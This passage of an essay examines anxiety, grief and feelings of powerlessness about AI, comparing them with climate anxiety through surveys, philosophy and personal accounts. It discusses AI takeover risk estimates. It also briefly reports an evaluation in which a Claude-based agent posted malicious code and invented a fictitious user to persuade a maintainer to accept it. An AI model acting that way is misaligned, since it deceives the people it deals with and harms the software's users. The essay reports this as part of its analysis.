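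The term "AI anxiety" might have the same effect. If so, campaigners who use it to win sympathy could be losing some. But Gregersen's team tested one term in one country, and she doubts that the result necessarily holds elsewhere. The experiment could be repeated for AI with only a few changes to the text.

### Whether fear of AI fits the evidence

The argument that anxiety is healthy depends on the threat being real. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, and the damage is already visible. The argument also applies easily to AI scams, which are costing people money now, and, with some caution, to the shortage of jobs for young workers. It is harder to apply to extinction and loss of control, because experts disagree about them far more.

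Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first, in 10.6 percent of 3,718 answers, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4 percent. Karanam says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the results counter media hype about extinction.

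These answers are weaker evidence against the fear than they look. Respondents named their greatest worry rather than estimating a probability, so a researcher who gave extinction a 5 percent chance and thought misinformation certain might well have answered "misinformation". The category is also narrow. Another 4 percent of answers concerned alignment and control (whether AI systems will pursue the goals people intend and remain under human control), and 1 percent concerned human disempowerment. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4 percent of answers, or somewhat fewer if they overlap. The answers also date from the summer of 2025 at the latest, before another year of rapid progress.

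In November 2026 two of the field's best-known researchers sounded far more alarmed. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. The next speaker was Paul Christiano, who developed a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems with their own goals would run the world and nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition of a takeover also included one that killed no one.

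Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (The Next Web, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for the board.

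Two alarmed experts don't show what the field as a whole believes, and no experiment can yet confirm a figure like 10 percent. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. But Christiano also pointed to behavior that testers have observed, though it falls far short of a takeover. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code, then invented a user to help persuade the software's maintainer to accept it.

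Fear can be reasonable even if Christiano is probably wrong, because the fear that a danger warrants depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as on how likely it is. A passenger who learned that her flight had a 1 percent chance of crashing would have good reason to be afraid, although she would almost certainly land safely. Now suppose she gives Christiano only one chance in ten of being right about a 10 percent risk, and otherwise expects no risk at all. Her own estimate should then be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent within a year, which is the same as for the flight. (The outcomes are not equally bad for her, since she might survive a takeover.)

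This reasoning holds only if the probability rests on some evidence, since otherwise any sufficiently terrible story would justify terror. A fear can also be proportionate to the danger and still not help. The passenger can get off the plane, but someone who has already done what she can about AI gains nothing by lying awake, even if her estimate of the risk is accurate.

The "healthy response" argument is therefore weaker for fear of extinction through AI than for climate anxiety. A therapist can tell a client who is worried about climate change that the science supports the concern. If the client fears extinction through AI, the therapist can say that experts disagree, but has no good grounds for calling the fear mistaken.

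### Coping advice and what researchers have tested

This uncertainty complicates treatment, because Jo wants clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. They can do that when a patient has a fixed and groundless belief that an AI system is watching him, but not when a patient's fear of a takeover matches Christiano's. Cognitive behavioral therapy, one of Jo's proposed treatments, has a similar problem. The therapist helps patients examine the evidence for a frightening thought and find a more balanced one. In Jo's example, "AI will completely replace my job" becomes the thought that AI may automate some tasks while the patient's judgment and ethical responsibility remain crucial. That is probably true for a nurse, but for a translator it is a labor market forecast that may be wrong.

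Jo also suggests gradual exposure, in which patients start with easy tasks such as having AI summarize a document. This might help Maya's uncle, who avoids the software. Maya has nothing to learn from it, because a good summary isn't evidence about the risk of extinction.

Two of the other treatments Jo proposes don't depend on the fear being false. In acceptance and commitment therapy, patients learn to recognize a thought as a thought ("I am having the thought that I will fail because of AI") and to act on their values while still anxious. Meaning-centered psychotherapy helps people find worth in relationships and responsibilities as well as in a job. Doctors already treat anxiety in cancer patients without assuming that their fear is mistaken.

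Much of the everyday advice would apply to either threat. Blashki tells worried patients to name the specific fear, rely on a few trusted sources, learn how AI works in their own field and ask who is responsible when it fails. In his experience, worries about health, the environment and technology all tend to ease once they become specific and actionable. Jo likewise advises patients to limit AI news, especially before bed. Sanae Okamoto, a psychologist at the United Nations University, told Scientific American that confronting fears of AI might begin, as climate activism does, with finding a community and working on solutions together. The same article reports that Kat Lyons, an animation artist, felt more secure and hopeful after getting involved in a union. Advice to try the technology has no obvious climate counterpart. Hale and Raney (2026), in *AI has sparked anxiety*, look to how earlier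 generations managed their fears.

Researchers have tested very little of this on people who are anxious about AI. Jo says that treatment studies are limited and calls for trials of the methods the review recommends. Cognitive behavioral therapy is an established treatment for anxiety and depression, which is a good reason to offer it to someone who can't sleep, but it may not relieve dread of AI. The evidence for teaching people about AI is a correlation between understanding AI better and being less anxious about it, but calmer people may be more willing to learn. The 47 operating-room nurses became more anxious after their course. Blashki and the psychologists in Scientific American offer professional judgment and cite no trials of their advice.

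Climate research can't fill this gap by analogy. Williams still calls it a long-term goal to learn how climate anxiety can encourage useful behavior without causing harm. Even a therapy that reliably eased climate distress would need a new trial with people who fear AI. Researchers could randomly assign people who lose sleep over AI to acceptance and commitment therapy or to a waiting list, then measure their sleep, their work and their beliefs about the danger separately. If the people given therapy slept better but their estimates of the risk stayed the same, the therapy would have relieved their suffering without weakening a belief that might be right.

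## Grief over AI and grief over nature: personal accounts and philosophical analysis

Some people describe their feelings about AI as grief rather than anxiety. The losses they name range from the pleasure of writing code by hand to the future of the human species.

### What people mourn

Programmers can grieve for their craft even if they lose no income. In *We mourn our craft*, Lawson (2026) predicts that they will one day laugh with their grandchildren about having typed code with their fingers, and will secretly miss it. In a passage reprinted in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *We mourn our craft* (2026), he says they will miss molding code like clay, chasing a bug until two in the morning and being able to say "I made this." Conffab's *We mourn our craft* (2026) quotes his complaint that the remaining job is like that of a "glorified TSA agent", an airport security screener, with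 programmers checking AI-written code for anything dangerous.

Not every programmer feels this grief. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Les Orchard, who thinks AI has exposed an old division between people who loved the craft and people who just wanted working software. Nobody could tell the two groups apart when they did the same work all day, but they make different choices now that a machine can write the code. When the journalist Clive Thompson talked to more than 70 developers for The New York Times Magazine, only a few lamented the end of hand-crafted work. One of them, an Apple engineer, asked to remain anonymous for fear of getting into trouble, and Willison suspects that other employees are keeping quiet too.

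Other people mourn the worth of human skill in general. The web designer Brad Frost hears colleagues ask what their careers were for if AI can produce a website in seconds. In *Grief in the AI Age*, he counts identity and stability among the losses, along with livelihood. The therapist Matt Hussey writes in MindSite News that the fear of becoming obsolete is "closer to grief", because an exploited worker is at least still needed. The philosophical version of this worry does not depend on jobs. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman asks what would give life meaning if AI spared humanity but did everything better. He draws on the history of polar exploration, an apt comparison because nobody can be the first to reach a pole that someone else has reached.

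People can also grieve for a future they had planned. In *Mourning a life without AI*, Jurkovic (2025), who works on AI safety, writes that he had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's. He now thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years. He also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, so his life expectancy, calculated as an average, is enormous. He looks at his only pair of winter boots and thinks he will probably never buy another. Part of him still wishes things were normal. In *requiem for the hopes of a pre ai world*, another writer looks back on projects that never found backing, including a doctorate on the values of artificial minds and a national movement for life extension. Those hopes had mostly failed for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much of this loss AI caused.

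Some of this grief is for humanity itself. On April Fool's Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, announced "Death with Dignity" as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ladish wrote in a reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, that most of the post was serious. Yudkowsky argued that humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a workable plan for making advanced AI safe. He wrote that people should keep trying to improve the odds, but should think of this as helping humanity die with slightly more dignity, because a goal they expect to miss will not keep them motivated.

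He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, meaning the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity, whether the chance of survival rises from a third to a half (odds of 0.5 to 1) or from 0.1 percent to about 0.2 percent. A researcher who expects everyone to die can therefore still accomplish something on this scale.

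Ladish accepts the strategy but finds the name depressing, because it makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player works out which unlikely draws could still win the game and plays for one of them. Ladish says that picturing a wonderful future helps him get up in the morning, and that hope is compatible with long odds. So Yudkowsky wants people to face the probable loss now so they can keep working, while Ladish would keep trying to win until the outcome is settled.

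### Pihkala's classification applied to AI

*Ecological Sorrow* (Pihkala, 2024) classifies ecological losses using concepts from research on bereavement and on losses that involve no death. Pihkala matched the concepts to published accounts and did not test them on new participants, so they describe kinds of loss but do not show how common each kind is. The concepts fit some AI cases well and others badly.

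**Tangible and intangible loss.** People can see a tangible loss, such as a lake without fish. It is often followed by intangible losses of identity, status or meaning, as when the fisherman no longer knows who he is. A translator who has lost both her commissions and her sense of who she is fits this pattern. Lawson fits it less well, because he can still write code by hand. David Abram criticises programmers on this point in an essay that Willison quotes, *The machine didn't take your craft. You gave it up*. He argues that the valuable part of the work is knowing what software should exist and why, and that people still do this. His criticism is too hasty, because a programmer whose employer pays only for AI-assisted speed can keep the old craft only as a hobby, though the fisherman cannot do even that.

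The grief researcher Pauline Boss coined the term **ambiguous loss** in the 1970s for cases in which people cannot tell whether someone is gone, or in which only part of the person remains, such as a soldier missing in action or a mother with severe dementia who is present but no longer herself. Pihkala's ecological examples include winters when nobody knows whether snow will come and a forest without birdsong. Lawson's job resembles the forest, because the screen and the job title remain while the activity he valued disappears. Extinction through AI fits the concept poorly, because nobody can yet find out whether it will happen, whereas the missing soldier is already either dead or alive and his family just don't know which.

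**Nonfinite loss.** Researchers call a loss nonfinite if something keeps renewing it, often for life. Involuntary childlessness is a standard example, because every Mother's Day can bring the pain back. The usual response, chronic sorrow, rises and falls for years, and grief researchers regard it as normal. An alarming new report can renew grief over the climate in the same way. In *Anxiety*, Guest (2026), an academic in the Netherlands, describes something similar about AI in universities. She has cried and lost sleep countless times, and any day may bring another loss of faith. These constant reminders fit the concept, but her loss may not be permanent, since a university could change its AI policy next year, whereas nobody can restore a melted glacier within a human lifetime.

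Grief researchers call grief disenfranchised when others do not recognize it. Pihkala tells of Liz, a teenager who wrote a school essay about her love for a New Hampshire forest that a storm had flattened. Her teacher read it to the class to mock it. The Apple engineer who would speak only anonymously may be in a similar position. A reader of Jurkovic's essay wrote that 2025 was the first year family members would discuss derailed life plans without dismissing the idea as crazy.

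Yet people can disagree with someone's grief without lacking sympathy. Liz's teacher could have checked that the trees were down, but someone who tells Jurkovic that his children will probably grow up is denying that there is a loss, and could be right. People who work on AI risk also have a community that recognizes their grief. In Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech for a holiday gathering, the speaker remembers Hal, who died in 2014, and hopes to see him revived. The speaker had been thinking about Hal in the year when people began talking about death with dignity.

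### Field studies and blog posts

Researchers have studied ecological grief among people who watched their surroundings change. Cunsolo and her colleagues worked with Inuit communities in Labrador, where she found sadness, anger and frustration over the changing climate and described "a grief without end". In a study from Ghana that Pihkala quotes, a 40-year-old farmer describes planting crops that die. He says he is not a man because he cannot provide for his family, and that he has only his alcohol now. These researchers sought out people who would probably never have published an essay, in places where others could confirm the damage. Their interviews show what the grief is like but not how common it is. Surveys such as the ten-country study by Hickman and colleagues give a rough idea of how common it is, though it is hard to tell what respondents meant when they said "yes" to the word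 "grief".

The accounts of grief over AI come from people who chose to publish them, write well and mostly work with computers. An illustrator or call-center worker may have lost more without writing about it. Thompson's interviews come closest to a field study, and they suggest that only a minority of developers mourn the craft. But Thompson, a journalist, wrote "few" rather than giving a count, and he did not choose his interviewees at random.

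It is unclear whether anyone has measured grief over AI. Wang and Wang's AI Anxiety Scale does not measure it, and pollsters have mostly asked about worry, fear, excitement and anger. Anxiety scores cannot substitute for a measure of grief. A questionnaire on fear of job loss, for example, would not capture the yearning that fills Lawson's essay.

### Grieving for what has not happened

Jurkovic has no children, so whether he can be grieving for his family depends on what grief requires. The philosophers Varga and Gallagher argue in *Anticipatory-Vicarious Grief* (2020) that it does not require a death. People grieve for a lost limb or a former lover, and parents looking at old photographs grieve for the small children their grown sons and daughters once were. These cases all involve the loss of opportunities or of some part of one's own life.

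The lost thing must also be irreplaceable. Varga and Gallagher say that if an exact replica would end the feeling, it was not grief. They accept that grief can begin before a loss, as it often does in relatives of a dying patient, who grieve partly for what they have already lost to the illness but mainly for the death to come. They admit that such a broad concept of grief risks stretching the word too far.

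Jurkovic applies something like the replica test to himself. He expects that if humanity survives, technology will let him live out family life in a perfectly realistic simulation, but he does not want this, because it would not be the real thing. By Varga and Gallagher's standard, this is evidence that he feels grief. One of his readers reports no longer lamenting the future after accepting that a simulation would feel completely real, which suggests that the earlier feeling was something other than grief.

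Comtesse and colleagues reserve grief for losses that have occurred, so they would call most of what Jurkovic feels anxiety. They have a point, because if governments halted AI development tomorrow and he trusted the halt to last, his fear would fade and much of his sorrow probably would too, whereas no good news about the future ends a widow's grief. But a dying man's unexpected recovery would also end his wife's anticipatory grief, and few people would conclude that she had only been afraid. The comparison is imperfect because her husband's illness was already visible, while Jurkovic's expectation of disaster rests on a disputed forecast.

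The other possibility is that Jurkovic has already lost a future he had counted on. Pihkala discusses such losses as shattered dreams. He also quotes the pastoral psychologists Anderson and Mitchell, who count "abandonment of plans for a particular future" as a loss within the mind. On this view, Jurkovic's loss occurred when he stopped being able to plan for children, whatever AI does later.

Several of his readers deny that he has lost even that. One thinks he has a better than 90 percent chance of raising a family if he tries, and that he should say he does not *want* one because of AI. She puts the probability of superintelligence within 20 years at 1 percent, and the probability that it would then kill everyone within a century at 5 percent. Multiplied together, these give 0.05 percent. (Geoffrey Hinton would presumably find her first figure much too low.)

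If she is right, Jurkovic is mourning a possibility that he still has. His feeling could still be grief, just as a man wrongly told that his brother has died still grieves. The forecast could also cause the loss, because if Jurkovic has no children because of it, he will have lost the family even if the forecast turns out to be false. Researchers on anticipatory grief have long worried that people may cut emotional bonds early to spare themselves pain. A father who commented on the essay writes, by contrast, that if the world ended tomorrow, he would still have loved the two years with his son.

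Another reader objects that in a utopia only gratitude, or perhaps nostalgia, would make sense, but not grief for life without AI. Varga and Gallagher's example of parents is a good answer to this, because parents can grieve for the years when their children were small without wishing that the children had never grown up.

The argument from lost plans works less well for extinction. Someone who writes books for readers in the next century may already have lost the expectation of being read. But people alive today have not lost their lives, and they feel fear about dying. Varga and Gallagher's account of the grief people feel when they think about their own death does not fit extinction either. They argue that this grief concerns the harm to those left behind, and extinction would leave nobody behind. "Mourning humanity" therefore seems to combine grief for abandoned expectations with fear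 for people who are still alive.

### Bratton's five stages

Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, argues that much of the public debate about AI is a form of grief that keeps people from thinking clearly. *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* starts from Freud's claim that Copernicus and Darwin had each displaced humans from a privileged position and that psychoanalysis did so a third time. Bratton adds AI because it reveals that intelligence is not unique to humans. People lose a belief about themselves, and he thinks this loss can hurt like a death. He then sorts Western reactions to AI into the five stages of grief that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in 1969.

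| Stage | Typical claim | Bratton's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | AI is only statistics or hype | Critics change the standard whenever AI meets it |
| Anger | AI threatens human dignity or freedom | People often react to what AI symbolizes, not to what it does |
| Bargaining | Laws, ethics and shared values will keep AI under control | Nobody understands AI or its effects well enough for that |
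| Depression | Catastrophe is coming | An unlikely disaster has become an inevitable one in the telling |
| Acceptance | Machine intelligence was bound to emerge | Inevitability is a comfort because it removes guilt |

Bratton grants that each reaction contains some insight. His alternative, which he calls "non-grief", is to stop treating today's AI as a guide to what AI will become, and to see human intelligence as part of a longer evolution that need not end with humans.

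The stage model is a weak foundation for this because, as Varga and Gallagher note, stage theories have failed to account for differences in how individuals cope. Many grief researchers now prefer the dual process model, which *Ecological Grief and the Dual Process Model of Coping with Bereavement* (Pihkala, 2025) applies to environmental loss. In that model, mourners move back and forth between facing the loss and reorganizing their lives, and avoiding grief for a while can help them. A programmer who misses her craft in the evening and learns a new tool the next morning may be coping in this way.

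Bratton anticipates part of this criticism by saying that his stages come in no order and are "mere typology", not a diagnosis. But if the stages reveal nothing about people's minds, calling their reactions "grief" no longer explains why they reason badly. The scheme is also hard to test, because it assigns every reaction except Bratton's own to some stage, even calm acceptance.

A more serious problem is that labelling someone's emotion does not answer their argument. Guest is plainly distressed, and Bratton would presumably label her response as anger. But she also claims that universities have a conflict of interest when they sell out to technology companies, and that AI undermines their work of producing knowledge and educating people. Her distress is not evidence for or against these claims, so someone who disagrees has to show that they are false.

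Bratton does offer some arguments of this kind. For example, he says treaties could govern nuclear weapons because governments understood what the weapons would do, but they don't understand what AI will do. That argument would be just as strong if nobody were grieving. His complaint about inevitability applies to some people who expect extinction, but not to Paul Christiano, whose "coin flip" leaves plenty of room for prevention.

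Frost uses the same five stages more modestly, to describe feelings he and his colleagues have had, and warns that people move in and out of them. For him, acceptance means acknowledging that AI is here and probably will not go away, and then working to ensure that people use it responsibly. Bereaved people come to accept a death that nobody can undo, but much about AI is still undecided, and people who accept a particular future too early may give up influence they still have.

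## Powerlessness: who people think can affect AI or the climate

People who say that nobody controls AI may mean that machines are escaping human control, or that ordinary citizens have no say in what companies and governments do with AI. Either problem can occur without the other. A government could keep full control of its AI systems and use them to watch its citizens, who would lose much of their control over their own lives. Voters could also approve a reckless AI program that produces systems nobody can control.

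### What pollsters mean by control

Survey researchers have trouble separating the fear that AI will escape human control from people's sense that they have no say over it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey in which 1,515 people who rated the risks of AI as high explained why in their own words. Nine percent gave answers that the researchers labeled "AI taking over", and 8 percent gave answers labeled "No control over AI". The first label clearly concerns machines, but people in the second group could have meant a runaway system, weak laws or a search engine that won't let them turn the AI off.

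*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, included a question that is clearly about machines. Eighty-six percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Few people would turn down an off switch that had no downside for them, so this shows that voters want machines to stay controllable, but not that they expect to lose control of them.

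A Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 is harder to classify. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67 percent of 4,446 randomly selected adults said AI will have "unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control". Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity* shortens this to a fear of "uncontrollable consequences" and adds that only 14 percent did not share it. Both versions describe AI's consequences, rather than AI itself, as uncontrollable, so they cover permanent mass unemployment as well as a machine revolt. Seventy-one percent were concerned about such unemployment, and 58 percent feared that AI could put the future of humankind at risk. The poll also can't show whether respondents felt they had less say than others, because "people" includes presidents and engineers.

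Pew asks about individual control, specifically how much respondents think they have "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life".

| Answer | August 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 5% | 4% |
| Quite a bit | 9% | 9% |
| Some | 27% | 30% |
| Not too much | 41% | 40% |
| None | 18% | 17% |

In 2025, 57 percent of Americans thought they had little or no control over how AI is used in their lives, about the same as a year earlier. But the share who wanted more control rose from 55 to 61 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Only 17 percent were comfortable with the control they had, and most of the rest were unsure. AI experts largely want more control too, according to Pew's *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't be the only reason people want it.

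This is mainly powerlessness as a consumer. A young man quoted in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* complains that AI is "forced upon me" whenever he searches Google. If he could switch it off, he would have more control in Pew's sense but still no influence over which systems Google builds.

The survey question closest to political say is about representation. In March 2026, only 5 percent of American adults believed that the people or organizations leading AI development represented their interests, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Forty-seven percent believed they did not, up from 37 percent in April 2025, and 46 percent said they didn't know enough to judge, down from 54 percent. Most people who formed an opinion over that year evidently concluded that the developers did not represent their interests.

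Both meanings of control appear in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay by a pollster. The voters she polls lean toward worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control, though the essay doesn't include the margin. Young Americans in her focus groups feared that AI was shifting power from workers to employers. Among business leaders, 86 percent thought full ownership and control of the AI systems and data they use should be a priority. An employer and an employee who both want to be "in control of AI" may therefore want opposite things.

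### Giving up, or demanding that someone else act

People who feel powerless might stop following the subject, or they might decide that the government has to act because they can't. In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania twice asked adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It surveyed 1,330 people between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, and 1,241 people took part both times.

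| Group | "Too little", February–March | "Too little", June–July |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 68% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Independents | 61% | 61% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 70% | 74% |
| Aged 65 and over | 73% | 70% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 67% | 71% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily | 60% | 63% |

The overall rise is small enough to be due to chance. Only 8 percent said "too much" in either survey. (The center's spring announcement, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), put independents at 72 percent. The later tables probably give a lower figure because they count people who did not answer the question about party as independents.)

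Many people who are optimistic about AI also want the government to do more. In the spring, 83 percent of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little, as did 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. People agreed less about who should act. Fifty-two percent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 percent wanted the states to, while a third weren't sure.

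Opinion moved much more on data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new ones nearby rose 12 points, the largest shift on any AI question in the two surveys. Opposition rose among people who answered both surveys, so a change in who took part can't explain the shift. By summer, 69 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of Republicans and 70 percent of adults under 30 were opposed. Heavy AI users were almost as likely to be opposed (60 percent) as non-users (64 percent), even though non-users were nearly twice as likely to expect AI to harm the country.

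One possible explanation is that people can stop a data center. Residents can go to a planning meeting or vote on a ballot measure, and by the time of the second survey New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. Residents have no local vote on whether a company should train its next model. But Annenberg did not ask why people objected, and higher electricity bills alone could explain the opposition.

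Neither survey asked respondents how much influence they thought they had, so the results can't show whether people who feel powerless are more or less likely to demand regulation. Quinnipiac's poll does show that people can feel unrepresented and still want the government to act. In that poll, 47 percent felt unrepresented and 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The same people answered both questions, so at least 21 percent of adults must have said both.

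People who fear losing control of AI are also more likely to want stricter rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyzes survey answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that estimates how likely one answer is given another. Respondents who thought current regulation was not strict enough had a 60 percent probability of being strongly concerned that AI was becoming uncontrollable, compared with 29 percent for those who thought regulation was appropriate. This is evidence against the idea that frightened people mostly resign themselves, but respondents were only giving an opinion, and it takes no effort to tell a pollster that someone else should do more.

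### Four reasons to feel powerless

A person can feel powerless because she can't think of anything to do, or because she believes that her action wouldn't work, that nobody would join her, or that those in charge would ignore them all. Someone who can't think of anything to do needs different help from someone who expects to be ignored. Climate change and AI differ in all four respects.

Most people in rich countries can take many personal steps against climate change, such as flying less, eating less beef or insulating their homes. People can also act against some AI harms, for example by agreeing on a family password to guard against cloned voices, and workers can bargain with their employer over how it uses AI. But people who don't work for an AI company or a government can take almost no personal steps to prevent humans from losing control of AI or being driven extinct by it. They can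 still write to a politician, vote, donate or protest, as they can about climate change.

People disagree about whether individual action works even for the climate. A return flight across the Atlantic adds very roughly a ton of carbon dioxide per passenger, while humanity emits about 40 billion tons a year. Critics say that personal steps such as skipping a flight are trivial and distract from what governments and energy companies do. Defenders reply that people copy their neighbors, and that politicians who see voters changing their habits will be less afraid of a climate law. Both can be right, but even the critics accept that each ton of carbon dioxide not emitted slightly reduces warming.

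Refusing to use an AI product doesn't work like that. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 percent of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026. Companies went on building more capable systems even though half the country, for whatever reason, was doing without chatbots. A customer who cancels her subscription takes a little money from one company. If the danger comes from a single system that a company trains next year, canceling doesn't make the catastrophe slightly smaller, and it probably doesn't make it noticeably less likely. An organized boycott by businesses might matter more, because it could change what investors are willing to fund.

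Avoiding AI is also difficult. Sixty percent of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and few can tell whether a bank or an employer has used AI to judge them.

**Would others join?** People tend to underestimate how willing others are to act on climate change. Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed people in 125 countries and found that 69 percent were willing to give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43 percent of people in their country would. Someone who makes that mistake may feel alone even though most people agree with her. Two-thirds of Americans want more AI regulation, and people could easily be underestimating that support too, but none of the AI surveys described here asked people to guess what others think.

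In a ten-country survey by Hickman and colleagues, young people felt more betrayed than reassured by their governments' response to climate change. Canadian students wrote about being unable to bring about change on climate, but did not write this about AI.

Americans nonetheless doubt their government's ability to handle AI. Gottfried, Bishop and their co-authors at Pew found that 67 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May 2026, two-thirds thought government policy probably or certainly would not make sure that AI is used appropriately. Large majorities also thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain more power.

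The Pew and Annenberg surveys of early 2026 overlapped in time, so their results can be combined. If 67 percent of Americans doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively and 65 percent said it had done too little, at least 32 percent held both views, give or take a few points for sampling error.

Some of this doubt is about who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI fell from 70 to 61 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 percent. A Democrat who despairs of AI policy in 2026 may still expect more from the next president, and so may not believe that no government could ever control the technology.

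### The belief that it is too late for the climate

Fatalism goes further than any of these four doubts, because a fatalist thinks the outcome is already settled and even the powerful can't change it. For young people, the figure usually quoted is the 56 percent in Hickman's survey who thought humanity was doomed. This is a poor measure of fatalism, since someone can think humanity is doomed because governments are failing and still believe that governments could do better.

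*How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (Marlon et al., 2019) distinguishes two kinds of doubt in surveys of Americans. Constructive doubt is doubt that humanity will deal with climate change, because others aren't willing to do what is needed. Fatalistic doubt is the belief that humans can't affect the climate because it is in the hands of God or nature. People with more constructive doubt were more supportive of climate policy and more willing to take political action, while people with more fatalistic doubt were less so. Hope that people would solve the problem was also associated with engagement, but hope that the problem would solve itself was not.

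*Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019), which compared people across countries, similarly found that those who thought climate change could not be stopped were less likely to have changed their behavior and less willing to pay to limit it.

These are correlations, and the influence could run the other way. A man who doesn't want to pay a fuel tax has a motive to decide that the tax is pointless. Fatalistic doubt also overlaps with denying that people cause climate change in the first place, and someone who denies that has no reason to support climate policy, whether or not he feels any despair. (Experiments that raise people's sense of efficacy are better evidence about cause, and despair among committed activists is another matter again.)

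Expecting the worst doesn't reliably make people passive, either. Americans who expect the world to end in their lifetime are more supportive than others of action that requires sacrifice. Fatalism about climate change also conflicts with the facts. It is too late to prevent all warming, but two degrees would do less damage than three, so there will always be something worth doing.

### The belief that advanced AI is inevitable

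The nearest equivalent for AI is the belief that someone will build superhuman systems whatever anyone else does. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes close to measuring this belief. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published the results. Seventy-five percent thought AI as capable as human experts would be developed, while 15 percent thought the government or the limits of the technology would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67 and 23 percent.

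In its summary, Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73 percent of the same respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development. For superhuman AI, 64 percent thought nobody should develop it at all or not until it was shown to be safe and controllable. Since 67 percent expected it to arrive, at least 31 percent expected superhuman AI and objected to building it under present conditions.

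However, people can expect something to happen and still believe it can be stopped. Readers came closer to fatalism in Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*. Of the 1,787 who answered an online poll, 46 percent wanted to stop AI development now and 30 percent wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. Yet most of those who commented thought things had already gone too far. One wrote that it was too late and thanked God that she was old. The respondents were self-selected readers of a science website, and the poll did not offer "too late" as an answer, so it is unclear how many agreed with her.

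No study appears to have tested whether believing in inevitability makes people less willing to act on AI, as Marlon and Mayer did for climate fatalism. Bryson Gillette's figures give one reason to doubt that it does. Among people who scored high on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do, 77 percent expected superhuman AI, compared with 54 percent of low scorers. The high scorers were also more supportive of strong regulation. But the two groups also differ in many other ways, including education and income.

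The belief has a serious argument behind it. Advanced AI could bring enormous wealth and military power, several companies and at least two governments want it, and much of the relevant knowledge is public, so if one company stops, another can carry on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out what supporters of a race have to assume. One assumption is that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) would give whoever gets it first a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. Another is that some rival is already racing or soon will be. If either is false, falling behind is much less frightening and there is less reason to hurry.

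The second assumption is partly circular. Suppose two countries would each prefer that neither build AGI, but would rather race than be left behind. Both will race if each expects the other to, but neither has a reason to continue if each can check that the other has stopped. Whether they race therefore depends on what they believe about each other. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) makes a similar point about companies, arguing that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to think it is.

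This reply fails if the prize is so large that a country would race even after its rival had stopped. Trust would then achieve nothing, and only enforcement would help, such as inspections of the data centers where companies train the largest models. The answer therefore depends largely on how governments rank the outcomes, and they may not know themselves. History doesn't settle the question either. Many countries have banned human cloning and nobody is known to have done it, but nobody expected it to win them a war or earn them a trillion dollars.

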